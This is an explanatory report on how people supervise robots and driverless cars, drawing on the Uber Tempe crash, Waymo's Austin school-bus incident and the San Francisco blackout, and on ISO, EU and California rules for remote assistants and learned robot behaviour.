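A better policy eases this limit, since one person can supervise many more robots if each needs help 1% of the time. Some research fleets are already larger. Gao and colleagues mention Learning While Deploying, a system in which sixteen two-armed robots pool their experience and human corrections to improve a shared policy. Another system, AutoRT, schedules human supervision across its robots.

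Somebody also has to decide which robot gets help first. Suppose one robot has been stuck at a drawer for a minute when another begins to tilt a pan of boiling water. A supervisor who helps them in order of arrival goes to the drawer first. Ranking them by their chance of failing the task could lead to the same choice, because the robot at the drawer has almost certainly failed already. To put the pan first, the ranking would have to include how bad the harm could be and how soon it will become unavoidable. If both robots need help urgently, one of them must be able to wait safely.

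### Seeing inside the home

Remote supervision of a home robot lets someone outside the family see inside the home. The robots that Amin and colleagues used have three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist, and fold laundry that includes underwear. An operator who takes over from such a robot in a bedroom may see things the owner would not show a stranger.

To protect privacy, a company could let the owner approve each session, blur people's faces or block the operator's view of some rooms. Each of these can make the operator's help less useful. Waiting for approval takes time that the robot may not have. Blurring could hide which way a child is looking as the robot carries a pan past. If the operator can't see into a room, nobody can rescue a robot that gets into trouble there, so the robot should probably stay out.

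A robot exposes less of the home by asking questions than by being teleoperated. To find out whether a strip of tablets is empty, the robot could send a close-up of the strip, whereas a person steering the arm needs live video of everything around it. If the owner answers the question herself, no picture has to leave the house.

A robot that learns from takeovers has to keep recordings of them, which raises a further objection. *ALOE* stores every run, including those without any human help. Liu and colleagues found that, in simulation, Sirius learned at least as well from 500 runs as from the full collection, which held more than 3,000 for one task. But the rule that worked best discarded the runs with the fewest takeovers. In a home, the same rule would delete footage of uneventful chores and keep footage of the occasions when something went wrong and an operator was watching.

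## When does human oversight fail?

Human oversight can fail because the supervisor isn't paying attention, has too little time to take over from the robot, responds wrongly or has too many robots to help. Much of the evidence comes from self-driving cars, which have had human supervisors on public roads for years.

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

People are bad at watching for rare events. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular jumps and had to press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour session, and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. Someone who watches a reliable robot has a similar job, except that the signals may be days apart and harder to recognise.

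On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the operator had been looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

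The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but it also criticised how Uber supervised its operators. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one, and managers rarely checked the footage from the cameras that recorded operators. It also had no adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a system that usually works. Telling an operator to concentrate is a weak safeguard, because each week that the car drives well gives them less reason to watch it.

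Driverless taxi companies avoid this problem by having the car request help. Assistants at Waymo, the largest of these companies in the US, don't continuously monitor any vehicle. They answer specific requests from the cars, as Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains. Nobody has to stay alert for hours in case something happens, but the car has to detect when it needs help.

### A few seconds to take over

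Uber's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. When it detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless braking after false alarms. The warning to the operator sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

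Experiments suggest how much warning people need to take control. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles per hour. When the car signalled them to take over in a non-emergency, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds, or about 6.1 if they had been busy with another task. At that speed a car covers 144 metres in 4.6 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7.

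In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated driving and found that they took about 2.7 seconds on average. Drivers were faster in urgent situations and if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and slower if they were holding a device such as a phone. But these times only measure how long drivers took to first act, not how well they drove. In a 2013 simulator study by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers who got five seconds' warning decided faster than drivers who got seven, but generally drove worse.

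A warning system designed around the average would fail many people. If a robot gave 4.6 seconds' notice, half of the drivers in the 2017 study would not be ready in time.

Signal delay can also make a remote operator react too late. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven self-driving car companies about this delay. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and one company reported a worst case of 500. The investigation cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, whose operators may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, gave no figures. At that speed, a car moves about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, far enough to reach a child who steps out from behind a parked van.

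For a car that has stopped somewhere safe to ask a question, a delay of this size hardly matters.

### A wrong "No" in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to stop. The car stopped and sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

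This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which establishes that a remote assistant misinformed the car, but not why. The car passed the bus in daylight and clear weather. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied.

It seems unlikely that a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence caused the mistake, though Senator Markey's office asks about both. The bus was standing still, and Waymo gives a median delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres. Waymo accepts foreign licences for assistants abroad, but this assistant was in Michigan.

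The car's response to the answer matters as much as the mistake. All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's car had correctly stopped on its own and could have kept comparing the answer with what its cameras recorded. It accepted the answer anyway, so its request for help led to a violation.

Waymo could require a second assistant's opinion whenever an answer would release a car from a stop like this. But both assistants would see the same pictures, so they might make the same mistakes. If one answer in 200 is wrong and the second assistant repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both will be wrong once in 400 cases, and each of these questions will need two people.

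Better answers from remote assistants wouldn't solve the whole school-bus problem. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to correct software that could make them pass a stopped school bus after first slowing or stopping. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened a new query because most of the known violations came after the date by which Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The NTSB is also looking at other cases in Austin, including one on 25 March described in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). The preliminary report documents a wrong answer only for 12 January, so it doesn't support blaming remote assistants for all of the cases.

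CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least two dozen violations by Waymo cars. It also reports Waymo's defense that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year. Without the number of encounters for each group, these totals don't show who is safer. Waymo refused the school district's request to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, a remedy that depends on neither the software nor the assistants.

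### When questions outnumber assistants

An assistant who answers every question correctly can still be too slow if many robots ask at once. Take an invented fleet of 1,000 cars, each of which asks one question every two hours. Ten assistants take 30 seconds per answer:

Questions: 1,000 / 2 = 500 an hour

Capacity: 10 × 120 = 1,200 answers an hour

Share of time the assistants are busy: 500 / 1,200 = 42%

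If the questions come at random times, only about 1% of them will arrive when all ten assistants are busy. A manager might reasonably conclude that the company has more staff than it needs.

Now suppose that something unusual happens across the city and each car wants to ask every five minutes. That makes 12,000 questions an hour for the same 1,200 answers. The queue doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting asks nothing new. It grows until the waiting cars have cut the number of new questions to what the assistants can handle:

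cars moving = answers per minute × minutes between questions = 20 × 5 = 100

The other 900 cars are standing still. Each car drives for 5 minutes and then waits about 45 minutes for its next answer. If the cars' questions come at random times, half the fleet will have stopped after about four minutes.

The service in this example collapses because every car meets the same unfamiliar situation at once, even though the assistants work as well as before and no car has broken down. An average over ordinary days would never show this risk.

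### The San Francisco blackout

Something similar happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went out across a large area.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm its choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars. During a power outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but requests for confirmation spiked and the assistants fell behind. Cars waiting for replies added to the congestion.

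The overload built up gradually. A Waymo director told a city hearing in March 2026 that early in the blackout, the cars mostly took their turn at dark junctions and drove on. The Voice of San Francisco reported that by evening the cars were reaching more dark junctions and sending more questions, so replies took longer and some cars stayed where they were.

At 4 p.m., during San Francisco's power outages, Waymo was still telling journalists that its service was running. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended the service about ten minutes later. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive texted Lurie that all the locations he had reported were clear, though her teams were still finding new ones.

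In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and crews had to retrieve the rest. Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once. Reports of 1,500 stalled cars confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.

According to the blog of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. If human assistants treat each car separately, they may answer one that still can't move because the car in front of it is also waiting for an answer.

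At least three cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026). KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times to get the cars moved, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline should have been the backup for the assistants, but the same event overwhelmed both.

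Waymo's managers also had to decide when to stop the service. They told the hearing that they had wanted passengers to finish their trips and that the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. An earlier decision would have taken cars out of the queue before the evening, when questions increased fastest.

The public learned the scale of the problem slowly. In January a Waymo representative told the state regulator that cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). A judge reprimanded the company for initially refusing to disclose the number of stops, which it called a trade secret.

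Since then, Waymo has given its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It has also revised its emergency procedures, trained its hotline staff further and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. At the hearing, its representatives couldn't say how many extra staff it had hired for emergencies. They also wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into Waymo's software, as the fire department had requested.

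### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. The figure counts only people on duty, so the total workforce must be larger than the 70 that several news reports give. The ratio is rough because not every car is on the road at once and the 70 include a team that deals with crashes and emergency services.

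Waymo's fleet had grown to more than 3,800 cars by September, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, which still cites the earlier staffing figure. If the number of assistants on duty hadn't changed, each would have had about 54 cars. Reports in October put the planned fleet at 20,000, which would mean 286 cars per assistant with the same staffing. Waymo will presumably hire more people, but each assistant could also safely handle more cars if the cars requested help less often.

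None of the seven companies told Senator Markey's office how often its cars ask for help. Waymo's own figures do set an upper limit, since its cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week in February:

70 assistants × 168 hours × 3,600 seconds / 400,000 rides = 106 seconds per ride

Even if the assistants were always busy, they could spend less than two minutes on the average ride. The true figure is lower, because queues would form every day if the assistants had no free time.

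A few dozen remote assistants support Waymo's cars, which drive over four million miles a week, and most passengers presumably never notice them. This is good evidence that remote help works in ordinary conditions. *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, found that Waymo cars have 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Domonoske adds that the comparison includes very bad human drivers, and that many experts would prefer to compare the cars with professionals or with drivers on good behaviour. The figure also covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the safety is due to the assistants.

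A crash rate also doesn't include an ambulance's 40-minute wait. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing in San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for disasters, and the blackout supports both claims.

### Fewer questions or more people?

The invented fleet shows how much each remedy could achieve during an emergency. The table assumes that answers still take 30 seconds.

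| Assistants | Each car asks every | Cars moving | Cars waiting or getting an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 hours (an ordinary day) | 996 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 minutes | 100 | 900 |
| 20 | 5 minutes | 200 | 800 |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 200 | 800 |
| 20 | 10 minutes | 400 | 600 |
| 100 | 5 minutes | about 900 | about 100 |

Doubling the staff and halving the number of questions from each car help equally, but neither alone is nearly enough to keep most of the fleet moving. That would require ten times the staff or about a tenth as many questions from each car.

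Asking less often is probably more practical when the cars all have the same question. An assistant who has confirmed that a district has no power doesn't need to confirm it again for every car at every junction. Waymo's update takes this approach by giving the whole fleet information about the outage. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, goes further and argues that the cars could have avoided the jams if they hadn't needed human confirmation at all. The 7,000 crossings partly support him, but they don't show how many of the cars that asked would have made a mistake without an answer.

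A car can avoid some stops by requesting human help earlier. If it detects an unlit traffic light 40 seconds before reaching it, it can send the request while still moving, and on an ordinary day the answer will arrive before the car reaches the junction. During the blackout, replies took so long that this would have made little difference.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require companies to keep backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to a Reuters analysis in the Cyprus Mail. Waymo says it can already bring in more assistants when demand rises. Their response time matters as much as their number, since half of the invented fleet stops within about four minutes. If reserve staff needed half an hour to log in, 900 cars would already be waiting. A system that ranks requests by urgency would at least let staff free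 the car in front of the fire engine first.

A good fallback limits the harm when no human answers. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that a car that can't reach an assistant in time is often designed to pull over. If 900 cars wait at the kerb, the queue for help is just as long, but an ambulance can get past them. During the blackout, Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park. But pulling over can also go wrong, as it did during the Atlanta storm.

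The evidence for training is mixed. The 129 takeover studies suggest that practice makes people faster, though this evidence comes from simulators and covers short periods. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, but that training couldn't help a San Francisco dispatcher who was on hold. Training also doesn't give an assistant more time. It might reduce wrong answers like the one in Austin, if Waymo rehearses such scenes and checks the results, but the company has published no error rates for its assistants.

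### Who takes the blame?

A company can also put a person in charge of a robot without giving that person much power to prevent harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 article, she argues that the nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure even if they had little control over the system, and that this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

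The aftermath of the Uber crash partly fits her argument. The NTSB found fault with both the company and the operator, but only the operator faced criminal charges. An Arizona prosecutor decided in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But the operator had a steering wheel and a brake, and the investigators believed that an attentive driver could probably have used them in time. Uber had asked her, though, to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, with no second person in the car and hardly anyone checking on her.

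The assistant in Michigan had less control. They saw what the car transmitted and answered one question, but couldn't steer or brake. Waymo chose the question's wording, and its software accepted a "No" while the stop arms were still out. Investigators who looked only at the answer would miss both decisions.

Overload makes it even easier to blame the wrong person. An assistant who works through a queue of 900 cars at 30 seconds each will probably get some answers wrong. Investigators could use a log of the answers to identify who made each mistake, but to find out why, they would also need to know how long the queue was and how many people were on duty.

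## What do standards and laws require of robots and their supervisors?

Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require companies with driverless cars to explain how they set the number of remote assistants on duty. Most rules for other robots concern the machine more than the person supervising it.

Experts write standards through bodies such as ISO, and companies can usually choose whether to follow them. Laws are binding but often leave the technical detail to standards. In the European Union, for example, authorities presume that a machine meets the legal requirements if its maker has followed the matching official standard.

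### Factories, homes and robots that balance

| Standard | What it covers | Harms other than contact | What it expects of people | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and the work cells around them | A few, such as a load dropped when the power fails | Trained workers who can stop the robot | Current, 2025 edition |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots in homes and businesses | Wrong decisions by the robot and, to some extent, damage to property | Users who follow the maker's instructions | 2014 edition current, with a revision in final approval in June 2026 |
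| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Falls | No supervisor's duties in the published scope | Committee draft in June 2026, expected by mid-2028 |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is the first major revision since 2011. According to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*, it adds explicit requirements for functional safety (safety that depends on the control system working correctly). It also covers cybersecurity and robots that share a workspace with people. A worker who has to stand near a moving arm to program it holds a switch that stops the arm when released. The switch protects the worker from being hit, but it doesn't prevent errors such as packing the wrong medicine.

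ISO 13482 is more relevant to the kitchen robot. The 2014 edition has a clause on incorrect autonomous decisions, which could cover a robot's decision to put a metal bowl in a microwave. The maker has to keep the risk from such decisions acceptable, but the clause doesn't set a minimum rate for recognising metal. ISO registered the final draft of the revision for approval in July 2025, and in its summary of the draft it emphasises physical contact and functional safety.

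Existing standards left a gap for balancing robots at industrial sites. When ISO proposed a new standard, it noted that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and that ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. The new standard will cover only industrial sites, not homes or places open to the public. It also excludes dangerous loads such as acids, and robots that a person steers all the time. The standard would therefore not have applied to the humanoids that kicked children at public shows.

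### Europe's rules for machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). It is meant to protect people and, where appropriate, domestic animals and property, so in principle it covers damage such as a ruined carpet as well as injury from being hit by a robot.

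But the regulation may not cover the kitchen robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and it doesn't define "household appliance". A robot vacuum cleaner fits the usual meaning of the term, but a humanoid that could also work in a warehouse is harder to classify.

The EU regulation requires some machines to be independently assessed before sale. The European Parliament's summary lists six such categories, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The certification company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't explicitly define this term, and warns that it covers much more than many engineers would assume. Makers and assessors could disagree, for example, about whether it covers a policy that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

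This category covers machine learning only if it performs a safety function, which is a function that reduces a risk and could increase that risk if it failed. Suppose a learned policy moves the kitchen robot's arm and hard-coded software limits its speed. On a plain reading, the policy has no safety function, so this rule doesn't require an independent assessment. If the maker adds a learned filter to prevent spills of boiling water, the filter does need one. The rule makes a robot with a learned safeguard harder to sell than the same robot without it.

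Robots with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within a defined task and movement space and record safety-related decisions. People must be able to correct the robots at any time. A defined task works well as a limit for a robot that only loads a dishwasher, but it is a weak limit if the task is "tidy the kitchen", because throwing away tablets could count as tidying.

Where relevant, the regulation also requires an autonomous mobile machine to give its supervisor an accurate view of its work and an alert when a danger is present or approaching. The supervisor must be able to remotely start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not run while the supervisory function is off. The regulation doesn't specify how early the alert must come.

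### Article 14 and the changes of 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems that the act classes as high-risk. The maker has to design such a system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware that they may come to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore or override its output;
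- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state.

The last requirement suits a robot holding a hot pan, since reaching a safe state may take more than cutting the power. But Article 14 requires only that people be able to intervene, and doesn't set a maximum number of robots per supervisor or a minimum time to react.

A robot's AI counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent assessment under the safety laws listed in the act, or if it is such a product itself. It also counts as high-risk if it does certain sensitive jobs, such as monitoring and evaluating workers. Tidying a kitchen would not normally be one of those jobs.

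The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed two sets of AI rules. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for AI in sensitive jobs now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

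The amendments also moved machinery to a different section of the act. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few articles still apply directly to products in that section, and Article 14 isn't one of them. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. So for about 18 months from January 2027, a new factory robot could be subject to the Machinery Regulation's rules on supervision but not to Article 14.

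The requirements to be copied over don't include Article 26, which requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A factory robot could therefore have excellent controls for a supervisor, but its owner would have no duty under this law to train one, although workplace law may require it. Article 26 wouldn't help the family with the kitchen robot anyway, because the act's duties for users don't apply to personal use.

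### California's remote drivers and assistants

California's rules are much more specific, but they cover only road vehicles. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* distinguishes between people who drive a car remotely and people who advise it.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Steers, brakes or accelerates in real time | Gives the car information, advice or a new goal, or tells it to stop safely |
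| State permit | Required | Not required |
| Driving licence | Held for three years, with a nearly clean record | Valid licence |
| Training | Certification for each type of task | Certification for each type of request |
| Fatigue | The company must assess and reduce the risk | No specific rule |
| Power to stop the car | Required | Required |

According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a foreign licence is acceptable. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. Remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no limit on their hours, even though California taxi drivers do.

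The companies also have to describe how they assign requests and decide how many assistants they need, but California doesn't set a minimum number of assistants or a maximum error rate. An assistant there would need certification before answering a question about a school bus, but certification wouldn't guarantee a correct answer.

Several rules deal with harm that doesn't involve a collision. Since 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, autonomous vehicle companies have had to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency services, and someone who knows the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, one dispatcher waited 53 minutes. Officials can also declare an area off limits, which gives companies two minutes to direct their cars to leave, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement,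 Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

Companies must also report "immobilizations", but a stop counts as one only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a junction while it waits for an assistant's answer may therefore never appear in these reports. Fewer than 64 of the 1,593 long stops in the blackout would have counted, so the reports would not have shown the public how large the problem was.

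At the federal level, companies must report crashes to the road safety regulator. In January 2026, a House subcommittee discussed a draft bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, that would also require makers of automated driving systems to prepare a safety case.

### Why learned behaviour is hard to certify

Traditional certification relies on behaviour that engineers can specify in advance, such as an arm stopping whenever someone opens a gate. An assessor can check the circuit and code against that requirement and calculate how often the parts are likely to fail. The safety functions of industrial robots commonly have to keep dangerous failures below one per million hours.

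A learned policy has no line of code for "leave medicine alone" that an assessor could check. Its behaviour comes from millions of numbers that training has adjusted, and a moved camera can change what it does. Assessors therefore have to rely heavily on testing. If a robot works for *n* hours without a dangerous failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. To show a rate below one per million hours they would need

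3 / 0.000001 = 3,000,000 hours

One robot would take about 342 years to complete this test, and 1,000 robots would take about four months. The result would apply only to the conditions in the test. If the maker retrained the policy, the earlier hours would not prove that the new version was safe.

The Machinery Regulation treats some changes after sale, including software changes, as a "substantial modification". A change counts only if the maker didn't plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that calls for guards, protective devices or measures to keep the machine stable and strong. An update that the maker planned doesn't count, even if it makes a robot start throwing away tablets.

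Engineers can avoid part of the problem by certifying a separate safeguard instead of the policy. Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data about possible hazards and stops the robot when conditions aren't safe, according to Mint. A safeguard that measures distance can behave in a fixed way even if the policy doesn't. But a safeguard that recognises tablets would probably have to use machine learning, and the assessor would face the same difficulty.

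### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The California DMV requires one that covers hardware faults, the limits of the intended design, AI, cybersecurity and daily operation. For driverless cars, it must also describe what triggers a request for remote help, what remote assistants see, how they train, and the average and maximum signal delays.

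No comparable California rule applies to the kitchen robot, but its maker could use the same approach. The argument would need to support at least these claims:

| Claim | Useful evidence | Evidence that would be too weak |
|---|---|---|
| The maker has found the important hazards | Injury records, near misses and searches by people who know the home | A list of collisions |
| The robot avoids those hazards | Trials on the real robot, including harmless tasks it should complete | Safe answers in a chat |
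| It notices when it is out of its depth | Missed failures and false alarms at the failure rate expected in homes | A test in which half the runs fail |
| The supervisor can respond in time | Timed takeovers by busy people over a realistic connection | A demonstration by an alert engineer |
| It stays safe after updates | Repeated tests before each release | Results from the previous version |

An argument can be weak even when each of its claims looks convincing. If an assessor is 95% confident of each of the five claims, and her doubts about them are independent, she can be only 77% confident that all five are true (0.95<sup>5</sup>).

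Test mileage alone can't replace this argument. California requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a company can test an ordinary car without one, and another 50,000 before commercial service. Driving 50,000 miles without a serious crash would only show that the rate is probably below one per 17,000 miles. The US has roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven.

### Flexible rules or proof first?

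Robot makers can reasonably object that one rule won't suit every machine. Brad Porter, the head of the robot maker Cobot, told the Wall Street Journal that people should keep the risks in perspective. His wheeled robots move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. Wei Ding of Noble Machines pointed out that a robot can take a person's place next to toxic chemicals or heavy machinery. If regulators demanded years of testing first, people would have to keep doing the dangerous job in the meantime. Detailed rules can also become outdated, and *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* finds that standards already lag behind the technology.

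Critics reply that the public shouldn't have to discover a system's weaknesses. After the blackout, Phil Koopman said that regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't require "some sort of proof" that robotaxis could handle an earthquake, according to the Cyprus Mail. He and Missy Cummings, the former adviser to the federal regulator, also want to require further permits for companies whose fleets exceed a certain size.

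Showing before deployment that a failure is rare can take more hours of use than a small test fleet could provide. As a compromise, California lets companies expand in stages and steps in if problems appear. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also restrict a company's fleet size, area, hours or operation in bad weather, so it can respond to a problem without shutting down the whole service.

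The case for further permits is strongest for failures that depend on fleet size. Ten cars could complete 50,000 test miles without overloading their remote assistants, so the test wouldn't show what happens when 1,000 cars request help at once. A company could find out without putting 1,000 cars on the road, by having 1,000 simulated cars send questions to the assistants on duty and measuring how long each car waits. In California, a company's safety case must describe how it tests its emergency plans, and could include this drill.
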